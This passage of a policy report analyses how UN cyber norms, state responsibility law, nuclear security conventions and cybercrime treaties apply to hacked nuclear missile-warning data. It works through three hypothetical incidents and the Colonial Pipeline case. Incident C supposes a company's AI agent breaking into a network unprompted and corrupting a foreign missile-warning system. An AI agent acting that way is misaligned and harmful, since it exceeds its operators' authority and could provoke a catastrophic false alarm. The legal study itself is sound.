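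The norm sets no deadline and no standard of proof. It would help little during a missile alarm but more in the days after, once it was clear that there had been no missiles and the argument was about who had broken in and how to respond.

The experts also agreed in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a state's territory or servers may not be enough to hold that state responsible. This helps a rival state if a third party tries to frame it, for instance by routing an attack through its computers. But the norms do not require an accuser to publish its evidence, and much of the evidence about a nuclear warning system would be secret.

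### Territory and requests for help

Norm (c) concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which are breaches of a state's international obligations that the law attributes to that state. A ransomware gang working for itself has no such obligations in the ordinary sense, so a strict reader could argue that the norm does not cover its attacks. The experts seem to have wanted a broader meaning, because the guidance lists non-state actors among those a state should not allow to commit such acts from its territory.

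The victim should notify the state where the attack appears to originate. That state should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to end the activity. Acknowledging the message does not mean agreeing with it. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks. A government that lacks the skill to stop the attack may ask another state or a company for help.

Norm (h) covers gangs more clearly, because it applies to "malicious" activity against critical infrastructure, whether or not a state has broken the law. A government that receives a request for help should offer what it reasonably can, but under the guidance it does not have to guarantee a result. The experts suggested standard forms for requests and replies, and a reply could include the kind of help available and how long it would take.

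A standard form is useful for a power company that has lost control of its network, but the owner of a missile-warning system would be more reluctant to fill one in, because doing so would reveal the break-in.

### Is a warning system critical infrastructure?

A state can designate its nuclear command systems as critical infrastructure, because the norms let each state decide what is critical. The 2021 guidance lists energy, water, finance, health care, telecommunications and elections among its examples. None of the examples is military, but the experts added that states could designate other infrastructure and that leaving something off the list did not condone attacks on it.

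Even if a state designates a warning system as critical infrastructure, norm (f) protects it only weakly. The first half of the norm covers intentional damage to critical infrastructure, but false readings on a data link may not damage the equipment. The second half covers activity that impairs the use of infrastructure "to provide services to the public". A government could argue that warning of a missile attack is such a service, but a rival could reply that the phrase means electricity and hospitals. The norm also applies only to activity that already violates a state's legal obligations, so it leaves open whether secretly entering a military network is lawful.

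The commercial parts of the system have better protection. Mixing nuclear and civilian systems helps the victim here, because the experts' list includes telecommunications. Interference with a telephone company that carries radar data would therefore fit norm (f) more easily than interference with the radar itself.

To strengthen its claim, a state could announce that it considers nuclear warning systems critical infrastructure. It would not have to disclose their locations, since the 2015 report invites states to share their views on categories of infrastructure. But rivals would also learn from the announcement that the state was worried about these systems, which may be one reason to leave the matter vague.

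### The 2025 report

A working group open to all UN members took up the subject in 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed the eleven norms and each government's right to decide which infrastructure is critical. The report does not mention nuclear command. It mentions the need to protect undersea cables and satellite communication networks, but the reason it gives is their importance to telecommunications and the internet.

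States called the increase in attacks by states and non-state actors, including terrorists and criminals, "a very disturbing trend". They noted that some non-state actors now have abilities that only states once had, and worried that the spread of commercial hacking tools could contribute to unintentional escalation. Both points apply to incident B, where a victim may mistake a skilled gang for a government.

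In the one main paragraph on AI, states noted that AI can create both weaknesses and defences, and that language models have made attacks easier, for instance by producing malicious software and deepfakes. They also wanted AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure. The paragraph applies to a criminal who uses a model to attack someone. It does not address an agent that breaks into a network without being told to, perhaps because the best-known cases of this came a year later.

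During the final talks, several governments complained that the draft's legal section did not adequately reflect discussions of state responsibility and due diligence, according to Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. The adopted text says only that states expressed views on these subjects, without recording any agreement. These are the two most important legal questions for a victim of incident B.

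### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The working group's successor is a permanent UN forum that diplomats call the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the plan for it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda for later sessions or on who would help lead the expert discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

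Governments resolved the dispute over the agenda by the first full session, which ran from 20 to 24 July in New York under Egriselda López of El Salvador. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), several speakers described AI as a way to automate the search for vulnerabilities and to help less capable attackers. Others were concerned that state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that states were using proxies so they could deny involvement.

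Two groups are due to start more detailed work on 7 December. One, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure, including those from advances in technology. The other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the skills and institutions that countries need to protect that infrastructure. The groups can send draft recommendations to the full session but cannot impose anything on states.

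The first group's subject is broad enough to include a stray AI agent. But delegates also wanted to avoid repeating other UN discussions of AI, and UNIDIR gives AI governance as an example. Incident C could go unaddressed, because the talks on military AI are not about civilian agents and the cyber talks may leave the control of AI to other forums.

Companies could help explain how such agents behave, but any state can object to an organisation's accreditation. Russia objected to four organisations, according to Italy's delegate. Some governments thought such objections deprived the talks of expertise, while others defended them as a way to keep the talks from becoming politicised.

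### A directory of contacts

Since 9 May 2024 the UN has run a Global Points of Contact Directory, in which governments can list diplomats and technical staff to contact about a cyber incident. It is open to all UN member states, so it could in principle connect China with India, or the United States with North Korea. The UN tests the contacts every six months by sending them a message. Officials practised using the directory in four days of simulations in March 2025. The secretariat has also written a sample message, which states may choose to use.

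At the July session, many governments praised the directory but few described using it in a real emergency. In the debate on 23 July, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina said that test messages were not enough and that states needed the confidence to use the directory when needed. Israel still wanted to make it a tool for crisis communication. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials often have to run several contact networks, and that trust depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

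Vanuatu's remark identifies the directory's main weakness for nuclear warning, which is that the person who answers may have no quick way to reach a missile-warning centre. The US–China channel has the same weakness. The directory would still be better than searching a foreign ministry's website for a telephone number, and a state could list someone with a direct line to its military command.

Tonga is a more encouraging example of how contacts can help. When hackers attacked its health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly through its existing relationships with partners, and it later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. Unlike nuclear rivals, these governments trusted each other before the attack.

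### When a group acts for a state

To hold a state legally responsible for an attack, the victim must show that the attack counts as the state's own act. The main rules on attribution are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of these rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as an obligation.

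A state is responsible for its own officials, so an attack by its military hackers counts as the state's act even if they exceeded their orders. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if the group carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

"Control" is a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses, which would have required effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" over organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

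If a government gave a criminal group money and hacking tools, and the group later chose to attack a radar network, the attack would therefore probably not count as the government's act. The government could still have broken the law by supporting the group. The Court held the United States responsible for arming and training the Contras, even though it did not attribute all of the Contras' conduct to the United States.

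Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges conduct and adopts it as its own. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the Court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. But Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it, which made Iran responsible for what followed. Praising a cyberattack afterwards would not usually be enough, and neither would refusing to extradite the hackers. A government that publicly took over the operation and continued to send the false data would be much more likely to be responsible.

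Attribution also requires facts, which are usually harder to establish than the legal test. Delegates from Malawi and Costa Rica both distinguished technical from legal attribution in the 22 July debate, according to the United Nations transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The distinction matters more now that an attacker's skill is a poor indication of whether a state was involved.

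### Is due diligence law?

If the attack is not the state's own act, the victim can argue that the state failed to stop it. This argument rests on due diligence, the duty of a state not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. Governments agree in norm (c) that they should do this in cyberspace, but they do not agree on whether the law requires it.

Supporters begin with the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, whoever had laid them. It based this partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Supporters argue that the same principle should apply to acts carried out with computers.

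The European Union counts due diligence among the fundamental rules and principles of international law that apply in cyberspace, and Estonia described it in July as an obligation. South Africa's delegate started from the voluntary norm and concluded that a state "must" take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of harmful activity. Colombia wanted clearer guidance on those steps and technical help for states that cannot detect malicious activity on their territory.

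Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have publicly doubted that a binding rule specific to cyberspace exists. They point to the lack of consistent state practice, and the British government also considers it significant that states wrote the idea as a non-binding norm. The 2015 report partly supports this view. It says in a single sentence that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts, but only that they "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts.

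The change from "must" to "should" is good evidence of what the experts were willing to agree on, but it doesn't prove that no duty exists. States also agreed that the norms do not replace or alter their obligations under international law, so a rule can be voluntary in a UN report and still be binding under older law. State practice gives the doubters a better argument, because governments often complain about hackers abroad without accusing the host state of breaking a due diligence rule.

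Even if it were binding law, the duty would apply only when a government knew about the activity, and it would require only reasonable steps. A government that tried and failed to find the hackers would not be in breach. A duty based on territory is also hard to apply where the lawful government has no control and the occupying state denies responsibility. Ukraine's delegate raised this difficulty in July by accusing Russia's administrations in occupied Ukrainian territory of letting cybercrime flourish.

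### Countermeasures and necessity

The disagreement over due diligence affects how a victim state may respond. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted because it responds to another state's breach. For example, a victim might disable a server in the attacking state to make that state stop its attack. Under Article 49 of the International Law Commission's articles, a victim may take countermeasures only against a state responsible for an internationally wrongful act.

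A countermeasure suspends a legal duty owed to the target state, and that state's own breach justifies the suspension, so a countermeasure cannot lawfully target an innocent state. The response must also be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once the responsible state complies. Before acting, the victim would normally have to demand that the responsible state stop, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

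A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks international law, even if it made an honest mistake. If it disabled Chinese servers because it wrongly believed China had attacked it, China could then take countermeasures of its own. The third party in incident A could therefore provoke two rivals into a chain of retaliation, even though only the third party had broken the law on purpose.

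A victim state cannot take countermeasures in this sense against a gang, because a gang is not a state. But if due diligence is binding, the gang's home government commits a breach of its own when it knowingly does nothing, and the victim may take countermeasures against that government. If it is only a norm, the government's inaction does not give the victim that right.

A state can plead necessity even when the states affected have done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, it may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states affected. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck outside British territorial waters to burn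 the oil. The oil endangered Britain even though Liberia had not attacked it.

A victim of incident B might similarly disable a server in a third country that was sending false missile data. It would have to be nearly certain that the server was the source and that shutting it down would not harm other users of the machine, such as a hospital. The requirement that the act be "the only way" is also strict. If officers could disconnect the affected link and rely on another sensor, they would have a lawful alternative, so a state with a well-designed warning system would have a weaker plea.

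A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, and leaving a known security flaw unrepaired for years might count as doing so. A state that does rely on necessity may still have to compensate those it harms. Neither necessity nor countermeasures would allow a missile strike. For that, the state would have to claim self-defence against an armed attack, and false readings that injure nobody would be a very weak basis for that claim.

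### The Colonial Pipeline attack

The best-known case of one nuclear power asking another to deal with hackers in its territory began on 7 May 2021, when Colonial Pipeline discovered that the ransomware group DarkSide had encrypted files on its business network. The company's pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Colonial shut it down as a precaution, and many filling stations ran out of petrol. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

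Ransomware was already common, and SIPRI cites an estimate that it affected one in every 61 organisations each week that year. This attack became a diplomatic matter because it affected the fuel supply. President Biden said the United States did not believe the Russian government was involved, but had strong reason to think the criminals lived in Russia. He added that Russia had some responsibility to deal with them.

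Biden's response was close to what the norms recommend. He distinguished the gang from the state, as norm (b) implies, but still expected the state to act, as norms (c) and (h) suggest. The pipeline was plainly critical infrastructure, which norm (h) covers. He did not need to prove that Moscow controlled DarkSide, because he was asking Russia for help, not accusing it of the attack.

At their summit in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to cyberattacks. These were the American government's standard categories, which include energy, communications and government facilities but do not list nuclear command separately. Putin complained that the United States had failed to answer Russia's requests about cyberattacks. The two presidents agreed that their experts would discuss the subject.

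A second group, REvil, used software from the American company Kaseya to spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses in early July. Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July and told reporters that he expected Russia to act against ransomware operations in its territory "even though it's not sponsored by the state", if the United States supplied enough information about the culprits. The Kremlin replied that American agencies had sent no requests in the previous month.

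The governments publicly disagreed about whether anyone had asked for help. That same year, the experts had recommended a standard form and an acknowledgement of receipt, which would have settled at least this part of the dispute.

On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had detained members of REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and in April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel for talks on cyber security.

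The arrests show that Russia could act against such groups when it chose to. They are weak evidence that it felt obliged to, because it acted during a crisis over Ukraine, when a friendly gesture might have been useful. The arrests also came eight months after the pipeline closed. That delay may be reasonable for a criminal investigation, but a false missile alarm would have been recognised as false or acted on within the first hour.

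### Incidents A, B and C under these rules

In incident A, the attack is legally the outside state's act if its military or intelligence officers carried it out. Which rule the state broke is less clear. Costa Rica's delegate argued in July that a cyber operation can be legally significant if it causes a loss of function or interferes with inherently governmental functions, and missile warning is surely such a governmental function. But Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. The ban on intervention requires coercion, and New Zealand noted that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive. Deceiving officers with false data does not obviously force their government to do anything.

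The victim's first legal problem is that it may blame the wrong country. Norm (b) gives it a reason to consult the accused rival. The law on countermeasures gives it another, because the victim would itself break the law if it took countermeasures against an innocent country. These rules protect an innocent rival better than anything in the declarations on military AI, but they would not protect it from a leader who believed that missiles were on the way and acted in supposed self-defence.

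In incident B, the victim could notify the state where the gang lives and ask it to help under norms (c) and (h). That state would not be responsible for the attack itself unless it had instructed, directed or controlled the gang, or later adopted the attack as its own. If it knew about the gang and did nothing, it would be in breach only if due diligence is binding. The Colonial Pipeline case suggests that a request may eventually lead to arrests, but whether and when it does could depend on relations between the two governments.

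Incident C is harder to attribute to a state because a company's AI agent is not a state organ, and the company's government gave no instructions. Even if the government had hired the company for a lawful task, that alone would not make the government responsible for unlawful acts during the work. Norm (f) does not fit well either, because it concerns activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports.

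The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines. Albania was responsible because it knew of a danger in its waters and failed to warn the ships. If due diligence applies in cyberspace, a government that learned a company's agent was corrupting another country's missile warnings, and said nothing, could be in similar breach. But the government would have to know, so if the company were as slow to report the intrusion as OpenAI was in Australia, its government might not be in breach in the meantime.

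Norm (j) offers more limited help. Under it, states should encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and the agent in incident C has found a serious one. A government that followed the norm would make it easy for the company to report the flaw without incriminating itself more than necessary. But the norm places no duty on the company, and reporting a flaw is different from warning a command centre that someone has already got in through it.

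### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia wants a binding treaty on cyber security and said so again at the July session. Supporters of a treaty include the National Association of International Information Security (NAIIS), a Russian group. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) describes progress towards new legal obligations as the forum's most important function. It favours using ideas from a proposed UN convention on information security, and argues that binding rules could help protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious software. China's position is somewhat different. In March it was the only country to stress that developing the norms further is as important as applying them, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

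Incident B illustrates the case for a treaty. States disagree on whether the law requires them to stop a gang, and a treaty could explicitly require it. It could also define what a government must do once notified and require it to acknowledge the notification. Voluntary norms leave both to governments' good will, which proved unreliable when the American and Russian talks ended in 2022.

The European Union replies that existing law is "fit for purpose". South Korea and Israel also opposed a new binding instrument in July. More than 100 states have now published their views on how the law applies to cyberspace, individually or through a regional organisation, and supporters of existing law would rather narrow the remaining differences than negotiate a new treaty. They can also argue that a treaty would not solve the hardest practical problem, which is that states can break the rules secretly.

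Smaller countries had a more practical objection. Kiribati, a Pacific state of about 120,000 people, sent three delegates, who between them handle the country's cyber policy, incident response and legal work. Its representative said that three years of negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all of the delegation's capacity and left the country's networks no better defended. Kiribati wanted help applying existing law first, though it did not reject a treaty. Malawi similarly saw a larger gap in putting the law into practice than in the law itself.

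Cameroon took a middle position. It did not want to assume that the law had gaps, but would consider new obligations if states studied the law and agreed that it did not sufficiently cover some situations. Incident C would be a good case for such a study, because governments could apply every rule of state responsibility correctly and still find that nobody had a clear duty to tell the officers on watch that the missiles on their screens came from a company's software.

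Supporters of existing law are more convincing about incident A, where the main difficulty is establishing the facts, and a treaty would not speed that up. Russia and its allies have a stronger case on incidents B and C, since the law is disputed in one and limited in the other. But a general treaty on information security would have to settle far more than missile warning. If it took as long as the cybercrime convention, a government whose warning system showed false missiles would have to rely in the meantime on voluntary norms and a directory of contacts.

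## The treaties against nuclear terrorism and cybercrime

A gang that corrupted a country's missile-warning data would commit a crime under the cybercrime treaties, but probably not under the nuclear terrorism rules. The nuclear rules protect weapons, radioactive material and reactors, whereas a warning network consists of radars, cables and computers. The cybercrime treaties cover almost any computer, including a military one. Unlike the UN norms, all of these texts are legally binding once in force. They require governments to criminalize certain acts and help catch the people who commit them, so most of their effect comes after an attack.

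### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member, although no parliament ever ratified it. The Council adopted it on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose obligations on all states in response to a threat to peace. Chatham House, a London research institute, counts three major obligations:

- **Paragraph 1.** States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
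- **Paragraph 2.** States must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, attempting them or financing them.
- **Paragraph 3.** States must control the weapons, delivery systems and related materials at home, through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export rules.

The resolution defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies as well as terrorist groups. But it defines "means of delivery" as only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry such weapons, which leaves out radars and command centres.

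The word "use" might cover some cyberattacks. Terrorists who launched a nuclear missile by forging an order would, on any sensible reading, have used a nuclear weapon. If they only corrupted the warning data, a government would still decide whether to fire, so it would be a stretch to say the terrorists had used the weapon.

The term "related materials" might also cover command equipment, because it includes equipment and technology that could support the use of nuclear weapons, if a treaty or national control list covers them. A state that listed its command equipment would arguably have to "account for and secure" it under paragraph 3. But that duty would fall on the victim of a cyberattack, and it is meant to keep such equipment from spreading, not to keep false data out of it.

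So in incident B, the resolution would not clearly require the country where the gang lives to stop it. The Seoul Blueprint has the same gap.

### The nuclear terrorism convention

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism took effect on 7 July 2007. The United Nations Treaty Collection listed 127 parties to it in July 2025.

Article 2 of the *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2014) makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a nuclear or radioactive device, with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage. It also prohibits using the material or device "in any way", and using or damaging a nuclear facility so that radioactive material escapes or might escape. For these acts of using or damaging, intent to force a government to do something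 is also enough. Threats and attempts are also crimes.

The definition of a nuclear facility in Article 1 can cover military sites as well as civilian ones. It includes reactors on ships and spacecraft, and any plant or vehicle used to store or transport radioactive material. Hackers who sabotaged a nuclear submarine's reactor could therefore fall under the convention. A missile silo arguably qualifies as a facility because it stores a warhead, but a radar station does not. Breaking into a facility's computers is an offence only if the intruder releases or risks releasing radioactive material and has one of the listed intentions.

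A prosecutor could still try to apply the convention to terrorists who corrupt warning data to provoke a war. Criminal law often treats someone who tricks another person into doing harm as the person who did it, as when a murderer gives an unsuspecting nurse a poisoned syringe to inject. By that logic, terrorists who deceived a president into launching missiles would have used a nuclear device "in any way". The convention also covers attempts, so they would be guilty even if no missiles were launched.

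That argument is clever but probably too weak to rely on. Unlike the nurse, who doesn't know she is giving poison, a president knows he is ordering a nuclear strike. Under Article 4(4), the convention also does not address the legality of states' use of nuclear weapons, which suggests that the negotiators were not thinking of launches by governments. Even if the argument held, it would not cover a ransomware gang, because an intent to extort money counts only if the gang also uses a device, radioactive material or a nuclear facility.

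A victim would have good reason to try the argument, because the convention attaches unusually strong duties to its offences. Under Article 7, states must take all practicable measures to stop people on their territory from preparing an offence. They must also tell the other states concerned "without delay" about any offence or preparations they learn of, though they may withhold information that would endanger their own security. They must name contacts who can be reached at any hour. For nuclear terrorism, the convention thus imposes a binding form of the due diligence that states dispute in cyberspace.

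Article 11 requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Article 15 bars states from refusing extradition just because the crime was political, though Article 16 protects people who face persecution for their religion, ethnic origin or opinions.

The convention does not cover the official activities of a state's armed forces, to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. Under Article 1(6), "military forces" includes people who support the armed forces under their formal command, control and responsibility. The exclusion might therefore apply to a contractor in a military cyber unit, but it would not apply to a gang that an intelligence agency pays in secret, because the gang is not under any formal command.

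### The physical protection convention

Governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979, mainly to protect material in international transport. The 2005 amendment also legally requires its parties to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities within their own borders, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The amendment took effect in 2016 and has more than 130 parties.

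The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2019) defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. The definition does not require explosives or physical presence, so a cyberattack on a nuclear power plant's cooling system would fit.

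Under Article 7(1)(e), interfering with the operation of a nuclear facility is a crime if the offender intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knows that this is likely. Knowledge is easier to prove than the intent the nuclear terrorism convention requires. Unauthorised access alone is again not enough, so a hacker who only read a power plant's emails would have to be charged under another law.

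Article 5(3) requires a state that knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another country to take steps to inform that country as soon as possible, whoever is behind the threat. The parties must also name points of contact. The duty to inform would be very useful for missile warning if the article covered warning networks, because a government that learned of a plot by a gang on its territory would have to pass on what it knew.

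The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does not cover missile silos or the data links used in nuclear command. Article 2(5) excludes nuclear material used for military purposes and any facility that contains it, which includes silos. A data link contains no nuclear material, so it is not a nuclear facility.

The military exclusion was deliberate. Nuclear-armed states were willing to describe their weapons as secure but not to accept outside rules on how to secure them. In the preamble, the parties recognise that each state is responsible for protecting its own military material, and state their understanding that such material is and will remain well protected. The original preamble, which NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, has published, already contained a similar assurance.

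| Text | What it protects | What it leaves out | False data in a warning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Controls on weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials | Attacks by states | Not covered, unless provoking a launch counts as "use" |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | People, property and the environment, against radioactive material, devices and attacks on nuclear facilities | Official activities of armed forces, Article 4(2) | Not covered, with the same possible exception |
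| Physical protection convention, as amended | Civilian nuclear material and facilities | Official activities of armed forces, Article 2(4)(b); military material, Article 2(5) | Not covered |

### Hacking as a crime

The Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in 2004. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, copies the Budapest Convention's main hacking offences almost word for word.

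| Offence | Budapest | UN | What the offender must do | What a state may also require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Article 2 | Article 7 | Intentionally enter a computer system "without right" | A breach of security measures, or a dishonest purpose |
| Data interference | Article 4 | Article 9 | Intentionally damage, delete, alter or suppress data without right | Serious harm |
| System interference | Article 5 | Article 10 | Intentionally and seriously hinder a system by entering or changing data without right | Nothing further |

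InterLex's *Convention on Cybercrime* reproduces wording under which intentional access to a computer without right is enough for the basic offence. The offender does not need to want a war or know that the computer has anything to do with nuclear weapons.

The missile-warning data chain in the test incidents plainly meets the UN definition of a computer system. That definition, given in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), covers any device or group of connected devices that processes data automatically under a program. There is no exception for military systems. An intruder who got into the chain would commit illegal access, and one who altered a radar reading would also commit data interference.

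An intruder might instead add false missile tracks without changing the real readings. This fits the offence of system interference better, because that offence expressly includes "inputting" data. Prosecutors would have to show that the false tracks seriously hindered the system. They would have a good case if officers could not trust their screens for several hours.

The UN convention also has an offence of computer forgery, but it probably does not cover faked missile tracks. Under Article 12, the forger must intend someone to act on the data "for legal purposes", as with a false entry in a land register. An officer looking for incoming missiles is probably not using the data for a legal purpose.

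Article 21(2) allows but does not require states to impose heavier penalties for attacks on critical information infrastructure. The Council of Europe has issued guidance on using the Budapest Convention against such attacks and against terrorism. Prosecutors therefore do not need a new offence to charge someone with hacking a nuclear warning system, though a heavier sentence would depend on national law.

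Article 4 of the UN cybercrime convention requires states to ensure that crimes under other UN conventions they have joined are also crimes when committed by computer. A hacker who caused a reactor to release radiation could therefore face a nuclear terrorism charge even if he had never been near it. But the article creates no new offences, so a radar still does not count as a nuclear facility.

### Which states have joined

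The Budapest Convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Two more states had signed without ratifying, and 13 had been invited to join. Its nuclear-armed parties are the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel.

Russia, which has not joined the Budapest Convention, proposed the UN cybercrime treaty. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and 72 countries signed it at the ceremony in Hanoi, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025). Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026 but only three ratifications. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it is not yet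 in force. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and can accede after that.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* entry lists three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France and North Korea signed in Hanoi, and India followed in September 2026. The United States has not signed. The database did not list Pakistan or Israel as signatories at the end of September. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reported that the treaty would go to the Russian parliament for ratification, with reservations, by the end of the year.

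No two nuclear rivals currently belong to the same cybercrime treaty in force. The UN convention could eventually link China with India, or Russia with Britain and France. It would not link the United States with Russia or China, or India with Pakistan, unless more of these countries joined.

### Getting the suspect and the evidence

If two countries have joined the UN convention and a gang in one corrupts the other's warning data, the victim country can ask for extradition under Article 37, provided the conduct is a crime in both countries, as hacking usually is. The country holding the suspects can still apply the conditions in its own law, and many countries do not extradite their citizens.

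Under the cybercrime rule, a country that refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its citizen must, at the victim's request, submit the case to its own prosecutors. This duty does not apply if the country refuses for another reason, such as doubts about the evidence. The nuclear terrorism convention imposes the duty whatever the reason for refusal, so one practical drawback of leaving warning networks out of it is that this stricter duty does not cover attacks on them. Article 24 of the Budapest Convention is slightly wider than the cybercrime rule, since it also covers refusals by a country that claims jurisdiction for itself.

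Preserving evidence is often more urgent than making an arrest, because internet companies delete their records. Each party to the UN convention must have a 24-hour contact point. The victim country can use this network to find out where the data are and ask the other country to preserve them for at least 60 days, even if the act is not a crime there. If the records show that the attack passed through a company in a third country, the other country's authorities must quickly disclose enough to identify that company and the attack's route.

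To obtain the contents, the victim then sends a formal request for legal assistance. The request must include a summary of the facts, which would reveal the break-in. The victim can ask the other government to keep the request confidential, but this offers little protection if that government is a rival.

The other country may also refuse a request that would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests" (*ordre public* means basic public policy). It has to give reasons and consult the victim first. This exception may rarely matter between friendly countries, but a nuclear rival could easily invoke it, especially if the evidence might expose its own intelligence service's methods.

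The contact points could in principle help during a false alarm. Their tasks under Article 41 include providing data "to avert an emergency", which the convention defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. A mistaken nuclear launch would surely meet that definition. But the network exists for criminal investigations and, like the UN's directory of contacts, has no established channel to a missile-warning centre.

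### Objections from rights groups

Critics of the UN convention worry more about its police powers than about its hacking offences. Ian Tennant, who follows organised crime policy at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports fears that authoritarian governments could use the convention as a weapon. Large technology companies stayed away from the signing.

The concern has a clear basis in the text, which requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that imprisons its critics for four years could therefore ask another country for their messages. A Council of Europe presentation warned that some states might ignore the human rights conditions, and that the members' conference was unlikely to check. It also described how governments could combine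 the rules on fraud, money laundering and corporate liability to target the assets of news organisations.

Defenders can point to several safeguards. Article 6(2) forbids reading the convention as permission to suppress free expression, religion or peaceful assembly. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, reports in *Decision postponed on the Cybercrime Convention* that the article resembles a Canadian proposal that 66 states had supported during the negotiations. A country may also refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. According to Digital Watch, Russia and several other governments complained that the draft had too many human rights provisions and that countries could use them as excuses not to cooperate.

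The Budapest Convention's evidence rules are broader than the UN treaty's in one respect, because they apply to electronic evidence of any crime. But the two treaties differ in membership, and the UN treaty is open to every government. Critics are right that the safeguards depend on who applies them. A democracy can refuse to hand over a dissident's emails, but nothing forces one repressive government to refuse another's request. The ability to refuse therefore protects people better when their data are held in countries with independent courts.

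Governments also disagree about adding to the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals for new offences, including the criminal use of AI. Russia also wants to cover extremism and public disorder. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a gap before adding anything. The United States has questioned whether the talks should proceed, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Governments will meet to discuss the protocol in January 2027, but they cannot consider adopting one until the convention has at least 60 parties.

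These arguments affect nuclear warning indirectly. The more suspicion the treaty attracts, the fewer democracies are likely to ratify it, and the less it will help victims find criminal gangs in other countries.

### Punishing the gang

The treaties fit Incident B better than the other two incidents. It is a crime almost everywhere, since many countries outside these treaties also have laws against hacking. If the gang lives in one party to the Budapest Convention and has attacked another, the victim state can immediately request evidence and extradition.

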